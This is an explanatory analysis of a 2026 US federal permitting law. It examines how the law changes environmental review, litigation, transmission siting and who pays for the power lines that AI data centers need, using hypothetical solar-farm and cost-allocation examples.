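States could previously refuse applications on broad grounds and had up to a year to decide. According to Joule Post, a refusal now requires "clear and convincing evidence", well above the usual civil standard of more likely than not. States must also decide on specified gas and transmission projects within nine months. The November amendment softened the September text somewhat by letting states refuse incomplete applications and clarifying that they decide which conditions are necessary to protect their water.

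Critics feared that states could no longer consider effects such as blocked fish passage. Arnold & Porter replied that states could still consider many of those effects, because the bill's definition of water quality requirements includes a state's designated uses for its waters, such as fishing or drinking. But the firm agreed that the new standard of evidence is "likely meaningful", though "by no means insurmountable". A state that wants to stop a pipeline will need better data sooner.

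The Act also doubles the term of nationwide permits from five years to ten. These permits approve categories of minor work in wetlands and streams in advance, so regulators will have half as many chances to reconsider them. Another provision limits when the Environmental Protection Agency can bar dredging or filling in an area, a power it used against Alaska's proposed Pebble Mine in 2023.

**Endangered species.** The Act shortens agencies' consultations with federal wildlife officials and ties the consultation deadlines to the NEPA schedule. Section 1304 lets states take over the federal role in consultations. The November amendment lets an applicant choose federal officials instead, and requires the federal government to take the role back from a state that does it badly. State control could help where a state has more biologists available than the federal office does, but it could also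 make a state that badly wants a project responsible for checking the project's effects on wildlife.

Bookbinder said that the September bill "effectively repeals" the Endangered Species Act as well as NEPA. The claim seems weaker for the Endangered Species Act. The species provisions, which the Arnold & Porter memo did not examine, mainly change when consultations happen and who conducts them, and courts may still stop a project that violates the species law.

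Courts could previously halt a project if an agency had skipped its historic preservation review. The law scholars say the Act prevents courts from pausing projects over such violations, as it does for NEPA violations. The change took effect when the Act was signed.

The loss of that power matters more here than in most environmental cases because a burial ground cannot be restored after a crew digs a trench through it. With air pollution, an agency can correct its study while a plant operates, and the developer can add filters later. The September bill also provided for more preservation funding, including grants for Tribal preservation officers, which may help Tribes respond faster but cannot replace a court order.

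### A solar farm under the old and new rules

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt solar farm on federal desert land in Nevada. The Bureau of Land Management starts an impact statement on July 1, 2027, finishes it in two years and approves the farm on August 1, 2029. The two-year limit predates the Act, so these dates could be the same with or without it. At the 2024 median of 2.2 years, the statement would have taken about ten weeks longer under the old process.

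A conservation group comments on the draft and argues that the Bureau overlooked important desert tortoise habitat. The Bureau disagrees, and the group decides to sue.

| | Old rules | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to sue | August 1, 2035 | December 29, 2029 |
| First court | federal district court | federal appeals court for the region |
| Construction during the case | judge may pause it over NEPA | continues unless another law justifies a pause |
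| If the study is inadequate | judge may cancel the approval | Bureau corrects the study, approval stands |

Under the old rules, the group sues in November 2029. Even if the judge lets construction go ahead, lenders may not want to finance a farm that could lose its approval. Joule Post estimates that a farm this size costs about $845 million. If the case causes the full 15-month delay that Resources for the Future found, a farm due to open in December 2031 opens in March 2033. If the group wins, the Bureau may have to redo the study before the developer can build.

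Under the Act, the group also sues in November 2029, but construction begins on schedule. In 2031 the appeals court rules that the study was inadequate. The Bureau writes the missing chapter while workers finish installing the panels, which can stay where they are. If the Bureau also broke the Endangered Species Act, the group could ask the court to stop work on that ground. If its only mistake was a poor NEPA study, the tortoises lose the habitat even though the group wins the case.

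If an administration that dislikes solar power took office in 2033, the old rules would let it revoke a solar project's permit and try to persuade a judge that it had good reasons. Section 1401 would require the administration to first show that its action fits one of the exceptions.

The Act does much less about other causes of delay, so a solar farm with a secure permit may still have to wait for a grid connection. Joule Post cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that the median project completed between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from requesting a connection to starting operation.

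The Natural Gas Act already gives opponents of an interstate gas pipeline 60 days, not six years, to sue over its approval after FERC has ruled on their request to reconsider, and it sends their cases straight to an appeals court. So for the pipeline's developer, the important changes are the ban on stopping construction over NEPA and the new limits on state water certification. These changes can also help the data centers that buy the gas, even when no federal agency reviews the buildings.

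### Does the Act repeal NEPA, or just cut delay?

The conservative clean energy group ClearPath Action claimed in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) that the September bill would reduce permitting timelines "while upholding standards of environmental review". This is true of some provisions. Moving cases directly to an appeals court and having several agencies carry out their reviews at once both save time without changing what an agency must study. But exempting a project from review lowers the standard for that project, and requiring states to have stronger evidence before they refuse certification changes some outcomes as well as their timing.

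Agencies won 71% of the energy cases in the Breakthrough Institute's review. In those cases, ending court-ordered delays would have done little harm, because judges found that the agency had obeyed the law. In the other 29%, the challengers had a good case, at least in part, and the Act would have kept the project's approval in force anyway. Supporters can reply that most of those projects would eventually have gone ahead after a better study, and *Seven County* rests partly on that idea. But some developers change a route or add protections when they face a serious risk of losing in court, and the Act gives them less reason to do so.

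Bookbinder's claim that the bill "effectively repeals" NEPA rests mainly on what courts can order. He argued that agencies will put minimal effort into their studies if a bad study cannot endanger a project. The November amendment did not change this central point. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law group Earthjustice after the amendment came out, Sankar (2026) still expected the law to be "virtually impossible to enforce, especially against bad faith actors."

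Bookbinder conceded in a footnote that the new limit changes less than it seems to. Judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over inadequate studies, especially since *Seven County*, because agencies usually reached the same decision again. Part of what he calls a repeal had therefore happened before the Act. But even a small risk of losing an approval can make an agency careful when hundreds of millions of dollars depend on it, and the Act removes that risk.

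NEPA studies should keep some value because, as Arnold & Porter noted, agencies also use them to defend permits under other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, and courts can still overturn those permits. An agency with a careless study may therefore lose under one of those laws. This protects rivers and endangered species better than it protects a neighborhood worried about noise and truck traffic, which may have no other federal law to rely on.

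It is therefore too strong to say that the Act repeals NEPA for most large projects. Agencies must still publish their studies and take comments, and opponents can use what they learn to lobby state officials or bring a claim under another law. But NEPA is now close to voluntary for an agency that chooses to do a poor study, because the agency risks little more than an order to improve it, possibly after the project is finished.

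## How much does the Act speed up data centers?

The Act probably does little to speed up the construction of data center buildings, which mostly need local and state permits. It does more for the gas pipelines and power lines that supply them, but most new long-distance lines will come too late for the data centers now waiting for power. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argues that the bill gave the industry some help but was not an unqualified gift.

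### When a data center needs federal approval

Nobody seems to publish a count of the data centers that fall under NEPA because they involve a federal permit, federal land or federal money. They are probably a minority, because developers prefer flat private land near substations and fiber-optic cables. Such a site mainly needs county zoning approval and building permits, and a state or local air permit for its backup generators.

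*Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes developers as facing "a dizzying set" of federal and state requirements, but many of the federal ones don't lead to a NEPA review. For example, the air permit is required by the Clean Air Act, a federal law that state and local agencies mostly administer. Congress exempted decisions under that law from NEPA in 1974.

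For a data center on dry private land with no federal funding, the Act therefore changes almost nothing about the building. It matters more in three other cases.

**Wetlands.** A project that fills no more than half an acre of protected wetlands or streams can often use a nationwide permit for commercial developments. The Army Corps of Engineers normally has 45 days to object, so the Act can't save these projects much time. A project that fills more needs its own permit, an environmental study and the state's water quality certification. The Act's limits on lawsuits and on state refusals could prevent long delays for these larger projects. Many developers instead redraw the site plan to avoid the wetland because it is faster than applying.

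**Federal land.** Building on federal land requires a lease or similar approval, which normally triggers a NEPA review. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Projects like these benefit most from the Act's limits on NEPA lawsuits.

The Act also makes the approvals harder to revoke. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) notes that the permit protections cover any kind of project with a non-federal sponsor, even though the drafters probably had wind farms in mind. A private data center on public land would qualify. *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents feared the bill would lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land. Merkley's amendment to keep data centers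 off that land would have removed the problem.

A federal grant or loan counts as a trigger only if it gives an agency enough control over the project. Most of the largest data centers have private financing, so this is still uncommon, but that could change if the government starts to support data centers directly.

### Two measures written for data centers

The Act's general approach is easier to judge beside two measures that singled out data centers.

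President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", on July 23, 2025. It covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the power lines, pipelines, turbines and other equipment they depend on. The order directed agencies to find existing exemptions from NEPA that could cover these projects and to make federal land available. It also directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, such as loans and tax incentives. If federal aid pays for less than half of a project, agencies are to presume the aid doesn't trigger NEPA.

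An executive order can direct agencies but can't change the statutes they administer, and the next president can cancel it. Trump's order revoked a six-month-old order by President Biden on building AI data centers on federal sites. The Act makes the results of Trump's order more durable. If the Interior Department leases land to a data center under the order in 2027, a later president could revoke the order but would have trouble revoking the lease. The U.S. Senate text of the November amendment counts leases and rights-of-way among the "authorizations" in its NEPA title, and its section on permit protection uses the same word.

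The second measure, the Protect American AI Act (H.R. 8037), has stalled in the House. According to congress.wiki's *Protect American AI Act of 2026*, the bill would have given opponents 90 days to challenge a permit for a data center or its infrastructure, and the permit would have stayed in effect during the lawsuit so that construction could continue. Environmental groups organized against the bill after learning that a committee would take it up in two days, according to Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*. Earthjustice objected that 90 days is especially short for data centers because developers often hide their plans behind shell companies and nondisclosure agreements.

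The opponents stopped that bill, but the Act now gives data centers with a federal trigger some of the same advantages. Opponents get 150 days instead of 90, and a NEPA violation alone can no longer halt the work. H.R. 8037 seems to have gone further by protecting permits during all kinds of lawsuits. The Act still lets courts stop a project that violates another law, such as the Endangered Species Act. The complaint about secrecy applies to the Act too. A resident who learns a data center's purpose only after the public comment period closes may have missed the chance to raise the issues a lawsuit would depend on.

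### Gas, on-site power and the order of the queue

A gas plant on private land is in much the same position as a data center. It needs a state air permit and usually state or local siting approval, but no FERC permit to build. The pipeline that supplies it is more likely to trigger federal review. An interstate pipeline needs FERC's approval, though one that stays within a state often does not.

Many developers now plan to build gas plants on site, an arrangement called "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) puts the proposed total at about 90 gigawatts, roughly 12% of the country's peak demand in summer 2025. Developers will surely cancel some of these plants, and a company may propose the same project in several places while it looks for a site.

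The federal government has encouraged this trend. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told developers without available power that "you got to bring the energy with you," according to a March 2026 brief on "bring your own generation" by Tiber Creek Group (2026), a lobbying firm. In December 2025, FERC also ordered PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

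The Act helps on-site gas power mainly by making the pipeline easier to permit. Its new exemptions cover some pipeline work, and states will find it harder to refuse a water certification. Whether that gets a data center running sooner depends on what else the developer is waiting for. Suppose that in January 2027 a developer orders large turbines that take four years to arrive, and starts permitting a pipeline that takes three years to permit and one to build. Both are ready in January 2031. If the Act cuts a year from the permitting, the data center still opens in 2031, because the turbines don't arrive until then.

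But if a lawsuit would have stopped the pipeline for two years, the Act could save those two years. Smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells also tend to arrive sooner than large turbines, so a developer who uses them may be waiting for gas rather than equipment. The Act therefore probably saves little time on average, but much more for a few contested projects.

The air permit is often the more important approval for on-site gas power, and the Act mostly doesn't change it. The November amendment has separate titles for NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, but none for the Clean Air Act. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data center for months while residents complained that it had no permit. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025. The Act would have made little difference to this dispute because it was over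 a local air permit.

Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, writes for an industry publication that the bill could also change developers' behind-the-meter strategies, meaning how they use their own power plants. Section 2108 deals with market access for "dispatchable energy systems", which presumably include generators and batteries that can run on demand. If a data center can sell spare power to the grid, its plant becomes a better investment. That could encourage more on-site gas or, just as easily, batteries.

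A separate proposal, the DATA Act of 2026, would go much further by exempting privately financed, off-grid power systems from federal utility regulation. Those systems would still need state and local siting approval, according to JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*.

### Solar, batteries and reactors

Solar farms and batteries on private land usually don't need federal review either, unless they affect wetlands or protected wildlife. The Act's faster reviews therefore matter most for solar on federal land in the West and for offshore wind, which always needs federal approval. Both may benefit more from protection against a hostile administration than from shorter reviews. Data center developers benefit indirectly, since they often sign long-term contracts for power from wind and solar farms elsewhere on the grid.

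Batteries can help sooner. A utility may be able to connect a data center early if the company agrees to use less grid power during the hours of the year when demand is highest, and batteries let the company do that without shutting down its computers. These agreements depend much more on utilities and state regulators than on NEPA.

Nuclear reactors almost always need a federal license, wherever they are built. The Act's title on nuclear licensing updates hearing procedures and addresses deadlines. Several technology companies have agreed to buy power from planned small reactors, but developers still have to finish designs and build the first plants. Faster licensing is unlikely to bring much new nuclear power to data centers before the 2030s.

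### How the new federal power over transmission lines works

Under the old system, the developer of an interstate power line needed approval from every state the line crossed, so one state could block a line that mostly benefited its neighbors. Missouri regulators rejected the Grain Belt Express, a planned line to carry Kansas wind power east, in 2015 and 2017 before approving it in 2019.

Congress gave FERC its backstop authority over such cases in 2005, but only inside the Department of Energy's corridors, and only if a state had failed to act within a year. A federal court ruled in 2009 that this did not let FERC overrule a state's refusal, and another court threw out the first corridors in 2011. Congress extended the authority to state refusals in 2021, but FERC still hadn't used it to approve a line.

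The Act could save years by removing the requirement that the Department of Energy study and propose a transmission corridor before FERC can begin permitting. DiGangi (2026), in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*, explained that the September bill eliminated the corridors and let FERC permit lines it found to be in the public interest. The November amendment adjusted FERC's authority but kept the expansion beyond the corridors.

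FERC's approval itself triggers NEPA, so a line that crosses only private land would need a full review if the developer sought FERC approval, but might not need one under state permitting. Developers will therefore use the new FERC option mostly when a state refuses or delays a permit.

A developer that applies to a state in March 2027 could open a new transmission line under the Act around the end of 2033. This estimate assumes that the developer must give the state a year to decide, as under the old backstop, and then turns to FERC in March 2028. FERC needs six months to prepare and two years to write the impact statement, and it approves the line in December 2030. The estimate also allows three years to buy the land and build the line. A developer whom a state has already rejected could go to FERC in early 2027 and finish about a year sooner. Either schedule could slip, since FERC still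 has to update its own procedures and landowners can go to court.

Even a 2033 opening would be a large improvement for the slowest transmission lines. Evergreen Action says that transmission lines can take up to 17 years to permit, compared with less than three for gas pipelines. The 17-year figure matches the developer's account of SunZia, a line between New Mexico and Arizona. SunZia spent much of that time in federal reviews, so state vetoes are only part of the problem.

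Some grid improvements could come sooner. The Act makes it easier for utilities to put new wires on existing towers, which can roughly double the capacity of some lines without a new route and can often be done in two or three years. For a data center in an area where old lines limit the power supply, this may be the most useful part of the Act before 2030.

FERC's approval of a transmission line also doesn't settle who pays for it, and the line won't attract lenders unless the developer knows which customers must pay. In *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026), Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called the cost-sharing rules probably the most important part of the bill and hoped they would encourage states to work together.

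The change also moves power away from the states. *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (Lawson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service paper that predates the bill, set out both positions. One side expected stronger federal policy on lines between regions to lower costs and improve reliability, while the other thought existing planning already identified the benefits and gave state regulators a greater say. In *The Senate permitting bill holds promise but needs amendments*, former FERC chairman Mark Christie (2026) described some provisions of the September bill as overreaching but argued that targeted changes could limit the harm.

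The Act's backstop authority for interstate lines helps data centers less than its scale might suggest. A new data center often needs a substation and a few miles of line within one state, which the backstop doesn't help build. Most of Texas, one of the busiest data center markets, is outside FERC's usual control. New interstate lines can bring more power to a region, but the local utility still has to connect each customer.

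### What is holding data centers up

Grid connections are one of the longest delays. According to JD Supra, a House committee heard that connecting a new facility can take five to ten years. Part of the wait is for studies, and part is for construction of new utility equipment or a power plant.

One section of the Act would help new power plants connect to the grid by speeding up the queue for generators. Data centers wait in a separate queue, run by their utilities, for permission to draw power from the grid. More generation eventually helps them, but it doesn't directly shorten the utility's study or provide a substation.

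Federal reliability rules may even add to the wait. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the grid under FERC's supervision, is creating a category for computing sites that draw 20 megawatts or more through a high-voltage connection. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm, told clients in May to expect enforceable duties from 2027, higher testing costs and longer permitting timelines. NERC has good reason for these rules, because if a cluster of data centers disconnects at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid.

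**Equipment** is also scarce. At the end of 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova had orders and reservations for roughly 80 gigawatts of gas turbines, about four years of production at the roughly 20 gigawatts a year it expected to make from mid-2026. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. The Act can't make factories produce more turbines, and the queue for equipment could grow if the Act leads more developers to start power projects at once.

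**Local opposition** has risen quickly. In Heatmap News polling, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Such totals count a project's full announced value even if it is only delayed, but they suggest that zoning fights stop far more data centers than NEPA lawsuits do.

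The Act appears to leave zoning to local governments. It also creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program, through which the federal government will help communities evaluate proposals. A county with its own technical advice might approve a good project faster, or it might find better reasons to reject one. Residents who can't stop a new federal pipeline or power line in court may become more determined to fight the data center at the zoning board.

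**Finance** tends to depend on these other delays. Lenders usually want a committed tenant and a reliable date for power before they fund construction. Faster approval of a pipeline or power line could make that date more credible, but it wouldn't help a developer find a tenant if demand for AI computing fell.

The Act therefore addresses the permitting of power projects, but equipment shortages, utility studies or opposition from neighbors are holding up many data centers. If factories catch up with demand by 2030, permits and transmission could become the main limits, and the Act's changes could then matter a good deal more.

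### Is it a "massive giveaway"?

On November 10, TIME ran Chow's article on environmentalists' fear of more gas-powered data centers. Its headline quoted critics calling the bill a "massive giveaway" to the AI data center industry. A coalition of 185 groups had made a similar case in October. One member of the coalition called the legislation "a golden ticket for huge AI data centers and tech billionaires" in the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026).

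The Act's text supports the part of the charge about gas better than it supports the word "massive". Pipelines get easier approvals, and they can be ready years before a new interstate power line. A developer who wants a gas plant on site in 2029 therefore has more reason to welcome the Act than one waiting for wind power from two states away. But the Act doesn't create a separate permitting process for data centers, and any qualifying project, including a factory or a hospital, can use the faster approvals. The sections of the November amendment that name data centers or computational loads concern data collection and help for communities, and the ratepayer section increases what these customers pay.

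A general law can still help one industry more than others, and data centers are driving much of the new demand for power. Fortune took that view when the House passed the bill. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) called the bill a major boost to the AI boom. But "boost" seems too strong for the next few years if it means that many more data centers will open on time.

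Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the bill, replied on November 24 that it was "not a pro data center bill". The group argued that data centers turn to gas because the grid is full and gas is currently the fastest power to permit, and that faster approval of transmission would let them use clean power from the grid instead. It also pointed to the bill's charges on data centers and its protections for families if a project fails.

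The argument about the grid is reasonable in the long run. Evergreen Action says the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year to clean up its power supply and built only about 300 in 2024. If state vetoes and slow reviews explain much of that gap, the Act could lead to many more lines and weaken the case for on-site gas.

Timing is a serious problem for this argument. Developers are choosing their power sources now, and a gas plant that opens in 2029 can run for decades. Many of those plants could already exist by the time a line approved under the new authority opens in 2032 or 2033. The new grid charges could also push some developers to stay off the grid, since a data center that never connects may not have to pay them. That depends partly on the rules FERC writes.

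Evergreen Action's claim that the Act is "not a pro data center bill" also doesn't fit its own explanation that the new lines will bring clean power to "data centers or anyone else wanting to connect." Easier access to power benefits a data center's owner, even if the power is clean and the owner pays for the line. The Act doesn't cap the number of data centers or their electricity use. The group has a better case that the Act makes new data centers less harmful to other customers and, eventually, to the climate.

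## Who pays for the power lines that data centers need?

Under the Act, large data centers will probably pay much more for transmission than they do now, and other customers will pay somewhat less than they otherwise would. But transmission is a fairly small part of an electricity bill, and FERC hasn't yet written the rules for the new charge. On the day Trump signed the Act, the Senate passed a second bill that would exempt some data centers from the charge.

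### How the charge works

In the U.S. Senate text of the November amendment, the charge on data centers is in section 2107, "Ratepayer protection". Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, a study for Grid Strategies, that utilities would have to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to reduce what everyone else pays for it. They call this a major shift in how the country prices transmission.

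Since the 1990s, FERC has generally let the owner of a transmission network charge a customer either the average cost of the network or the cost of the upgrades that customer needs, whichever is higher. It has generally not let owners charge both, which regulators call "and" pricing. Utilities have usually spread the cost of upgrades for large electricity users across all their customers.

The Act appears to move toward "and" pricing, in which a data center pays for its own upgrades and also helps pay for the lines that already exist. Evergreen Action says data centers will pay "their full share, and then some", with the extra money going to lower other people's bills. Those bills would not fall if data centers paid only for their own upgrades.

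A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. The regional grid again costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 megawatts of demand, but the new data center now adds 1,000 megawatts and needs upgrades that cost $150 million a year.

| Who pays | Data center, per year | Other customers, per year | Change for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares all costs | $105 million | $1,045 million | up 4.5% |
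| Data center pays for upgrades only | $150 million | $1,000 million | none |
| Data center pays for upgrades plus its share of the old grid | $241 million | $909 million | down 9% |
| Data center closes and pays nothing more | $0 | $1,150 million | up 15% |

The first row spreads the $1.15 billion total over 11,000 megawatts. In the third, the data center pays for one-eleventh of the old grid, about $91 million, plus the whole $150 million upgrade. The third row most closely matches how supporters describe the Act. FERC could still choose a formula that gives the data center some credit for its upgrades, and the charge would then fall between the second and third rows.

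When everyone shares the costs, other customers lose money if the upgrades cost more than $100 million a year. Under the combined charge, they pay $909 million whatever the upgrades cost. The Act should therefore help most where connecting data centers is expensive.

The combined charge costs the data center an extra $136 million a year. That is a lot of money to the region's other customers, but a 1,000-megawatt AI data center can cost $40 billion or more to build and fill with chips. The extra charge would be about a third of 1% of that each year. Few companies would cancel a project over it, though some might decide to generate their own power and stay off the grid. If they did, other customers would still pay the original $1 billion.

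### Which customers have to pay

The charge applies only to computational loads, so an aluminum smelter that used the same amount of power and needed the same upgrades could still pay the averaged price. In the example, the smelter would pay $105 million for service that costs the data center $241 million.

Technology companies have long objected to this kind of distinction. When a House committee narrowed a similar bill from all very large customers to data centers alone, E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* noted that the industry wanted the same treatment as other large power users and that the change could lead to lawsuits. The industry has a fair point about the wires, since a megawatt of computing strains them about as much as a megawatt of smelting. The best reason to treat data centers differently is probably financial risk, because many are being built at once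 and nobody knows how much computing the country will want in ten years.

Who pays also depends on which data centers count as large. Edwards, summarizing Heinrich's fact sheet, refers to "large" data centers but gives no cutoff in megawatts. Heinrich's earlier bill, the GRID Savings Act, set the cutoff at 150 megawatts, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. A high cutoff exempts small data centers that cause little trouble, but it gives developers a reason to split one large site into several smaller ones.

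FERC's authority also has gaps outside Texas. In much of the Southeast and parts of the West, one utility owns the power plants and the lines and charges customers a single price, set by the state, for both. FERC has traditionally left the transmission part of that price to the states, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in 2002. If the new rule doesn't cover these sales, it may do little in Georgia, a fast-growing data center market. FERC also has limited authority over public power systems such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the Memphis utility that serves xAI.

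### What FERC has to decide

FERC must propose its rules by March 3, 2027. It will then take public comments and issue a final version. Grid operators and utilities will have to rewrite their rates to comply. FERC took 13 months to go from proposal to final rule when it overhauled the queue for new power plants in 2022 and 2023. At that pace, the final rule on data centers would come around April 2028, and lawsuits could delay the charges further.

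The hardest decision may be which costs to assign to which data center. The cost of a substation next to the site is easy to assign because nobody else needs it, but the cost of a regional line is much harder. In December 2023, PJM approved about $5 billion of transmission projects, largely because of rising data center demand in Northern Virginia and the closure of power plants elsewhere. No single data center made those lines necessary, and some also improve service for ordinary customers.

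FERC could assign the cost of such a line to data centers in proportion to their share of the growth in demand. Or it could charge them only for lines that the utility would not have built without them. The second approach is less strict than it sounds, because a utility can nearly always find another reason to build a line, and all customers share the cost of whatever FERC classifies as a general improvement.

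FERC must also decide how to measure a data center's share of the existing grid. If FERC uses demand in the busiest hours, as many rates do, the data center in the example could halve that demand with batteries and pay about $48 million for the old grid instead of $91 million. That could be fair if the lower demand made some upgrades unnecessary. But if the utility had already built for the full 1,000 megawatts, the data center would be avoiding costs it had caused.

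Before the Act, FERC had started to deal with large loads but had not resolved all of the cost problem. In June 2026 it issued "show cause" orders, which require grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. FERC explains the orders in *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives*. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that consumer advocates from five states complained that the order for PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades, a question the Act now requires FERC to answer.

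### What the states can do

The new money has to pass through state regulators before it can lower a household's bill. According to Heinrich's fact sheet, as Edwards reports it, states "could" use the revenue to reduce rates for existing customers. They would have good political reasons to do so, but household bills might never go down if a state gave most of the benefit to factories or used it to offset part of a rate increase that the utility wanted anyway.

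The Act also contains a "Ratepayer Protection Floor". Goggin and colleagues describe it as a set of policies that states could adopt to protect customers further. Evergreen Action calls the floor's safeguards a minimum that goes beyond what many states do now. A floor would normally be compulsory, but if states can choose whether to adopt this one, it protects only people in states that adopt it.

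Evergreen Action says the Act also keeps families from paying if a data center shuts down or never opens. This protection, in the last row of the table, may be the most important. The owner of a new line recovers its cost over several decades, while a data center's tenant might leave after ten years. If the data center in the example closed without an exit charge, other customers would owe $150 million a year for upgrades they didn't need. A combined charge on a data center that no longer exists raises no money, so regulators still need the collateral, long contracts and exit fees that many states already require.

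*Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing that the number of special rates for very large customers has risen sharply since early 2025. The ramp schedules in these rates set out how quickly a customer will increase its demand, so the utility doesn't build everything at once for a site that may grow slowly. The average size at which the rates begin to apply has also risen sharply, which could leave more medium-sized data centers under the ordinary rules.

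The Act offers communities technical help and should also give regulators better data for judging these projects. Utilities will have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. National statistics now mostly combine those sales with sales to offices, shops and other commercial customers, which makes it hard to check a utility's forecast against what data centers use. Regulators could use the separate figures to see when a utility's past forecasts were much too high, but not to tell how many proposed sites will open.

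### Is it really $55 billion?

Supporters often cite a November 2 estimate by Goggin and colleagues that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than they might pay under current policy. Heinrich's office presented the estimate as a total for the next decade, according to Edwards. By that estimate, the bill would nearly triple data centers' payments from the $20 billion expected under current policy.

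The estimate compares two ways of dividing the cost of transmission, so it depends on how much data center demand connects to the grid, how much the upgrades cost, and how much of that cost data centers would have paid anyway. It covers the September version of the bill and doesn't account for the November amendment or the new exemptions the Senate later voted for.

A rough calculation suggests that the total is plausible. If data centers add 50,000 megawatts of demand to the grid at a steady pace over ten years, an average of 25,000 megawatts would be in service. The $55 billion would then equal $220,000 per megawatt per year, fairly close to the $241,000 in the invented example. The $20 billion under current policy would equal $80,000 per megawatt per year. If half of those data centers stayed off the grid or were never built, the revenue would also fall by about half.

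Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife Laura, supported the white paper. John Arnold has backed Grid United, a company that develops long-distance power lines, and joined the board of Meta, which would have to pay the charge, in 2024. His interests therefore conflict. Grid Strategies also works mainly on expanding the grid, which the Act's other transmission provisions encourage. These ties don't make the number wrong, but it would be more convincing if a group with less interest in transmission reached a similar one.

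Even if the estimate is right, the savings for a typical household are small. An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year, or about $27 for each of the country's roughly 130 million households. Households use less than 40% of the country's electricity, so $10 a year is probably more realistic if businesses get their share too. These savings are relative to what people would otherwise pay, so their bills could still rise.

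The invented example gives a similar result for a place with expensive upgrades. If transmission makes up 12% of a $160 monthly bill, or about $19, sharing all the costs adds 87 cents a month, while the combined charge takes off $1.75. The difference is about $31 a year, which most families would welcome but many wouldn't notice.

### The case that the Act does little for affordability

J. Mijin Cha of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University reached a much less favorable conclusion in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026). They told congressional staff on November 12 that the bill would speed up data center construction against voters' wishes, with "little or no affordability benefit".

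The best support for their view is that transmission is only part of the cost data centers can impose on others. Data centers also bid for electricity and for the power plants that supply it. PJM pays plants in advance to be available when demand is highest, and those payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year that began in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the new total to existing and expected data center demand. That cost, for one year in one region, is more than twice the extra amount the Act might raise nationwide each year.

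A data center that pays for all of its power lines can still raise its neighbors' bills if its demand raises the market price of electricity. Heinrich's fact sheet promised that data centers would cover their own electricity costs, but that doesn't compensate other customers for the higher price. An effective remedy would require the company to provide new power plants or use less power when supplies are short.

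"Little" benefit therefore seems right for the average household, at least compared with the whole electricity bill, but "no" benefit is harder to defend. If the same data centers connect to the same lines, higher payments from them mean lower payments for others, unless state regulators redirect the money. The benefit would disappear only if FERC assigned very few costs to data centers, or if most of the companies that would have owed the charge left the grid.

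If the Act sped up construction and brought many more data centers to crowded markets, higher power prices could easily outweigh the few dollars saved on transmission. But the Act probably does little to speed up data centers before 2030. New transmission lines could later lower power prices by bringing in cheap electricity from other regions, although that benefit would come from the lines themselves and not from the data center charge.

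National averages also don't show where the charge matters most. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* points out that new demand doesn't have to raise rates for existing customers. Where it doesn't, households need little protection. In a small service area with several huge data centers and many new lines, the difference could be much larger than $31 a year. The charge seems more useful as insurance against very bad outcomes in such places than as a way to cut the country's electricity bills.

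### How the Act compares with earlier promises

The Act was the fourth main attempt in 2026 to make data centers pay for the grid, and the only one to become binding law.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* covers the most costs. Companies promise to pay for "the generation, the delivery, and the grid upgrades" that their data centers require. More than 300 organizations have joined, including governors and technology companies. But the pledge is voluntary, and the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's summary of the GRID Savings Act called developers' commitments "just a promise". A company may pay more under the pledge than the Act requires. If it breaks the pledge, it risks bad publicity and possibly the president's anger.

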